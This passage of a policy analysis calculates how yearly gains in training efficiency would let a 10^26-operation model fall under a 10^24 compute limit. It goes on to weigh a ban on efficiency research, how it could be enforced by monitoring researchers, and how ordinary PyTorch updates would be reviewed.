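A training limit becomes weaker when researchers find ways to get the same result with less computing. If training a model takes *R* operations today and methods improve by a factor *g* each year, training the same model will take *R*/*g*^*t* operations after *t* years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that *g* has been about 3. The table starts with a training run of 10^26 operations and covers both this rate and a sixfold yearly improvement. The times are for 16 H100s running at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second in total.

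| Years from now | Operations needed, threefold gains | Time on 16 H100s | Operations needed, sixfold gains | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 200 years | 10^26 | 200 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 67 years | 1.7 × 10^25 | 33 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 22 years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 5.6 years |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 7.4 years | 4.6 × 10^23 | 11 months |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 2.5 years | 7.7 × 10^22 | 8 weeks |

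If training efficiency triples each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would fall under the 10^24 limit after about 4.2 years. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, the model would fall under the limit after 2.6 years, and a few months later someone could train it within a year on a cluster too small to need monitoring. Governments could lower the limits at the same rate, but after three years of threefold gains the 16-chip threshold would have to fall to about 0.6 of a chip, and inspectors would have to look for single graphics cards.

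The calculation assumes that the yearly gain stays constant and applies to small clusters as well as large ones, and that chips get no faster. It also assumes that the model fits in the cluster's memory and that its developer can get suitable training data. The resulting model would be only as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations today, so the table shows only when others could catch up with that level.

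Progress might well be slower under a ban, because researchers could no longer test new methods in large training runs, as they often do now, and some improvements may help only very large models. Progress could also come in sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

### What limiting research could change

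A ban on new research would aim to reduce *g*. If yearly gains fell from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5, a run that takes 10^26 operations today would still need about 3 × 10^25 after three years, and would take more than 11 years to fit under the 10^24 limit. That would give governments much more time to find hidden chips and agree on lower limits. The benefit comes entirely from slowing future work, so no published paper would have to be withdrawn.

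The ban could not reverse the gains researchers have already made. It might not reduce *g* to 1 even if everyone obeyed it, because engineers could still combine published methods that nobody has yet tried together. Laboratory employees would also remember their laboratories' unpublished methods.

Enforcement would be easiest at the large companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading ones employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. They suggest interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and protecting whistleblowers. They expect governments to notice a large secret project but admit that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach unnoticed. If that approach succeeded, its inventors could post it online, and copies would be as hard to withdraw as those of a leaked model.

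Officials would also have to decide which routine engineering to forbid. PyTorch's developers regularly make training more efficient, and the draft restricts only changes that reduce the computing needed "dramatically". Eleven changes that each saved 10 per cent would together cut the computing needed to less than a third, even if none seemed dramatic alone. To prevent that, the international body would have to review ordinary PyTorch updates before they were published.
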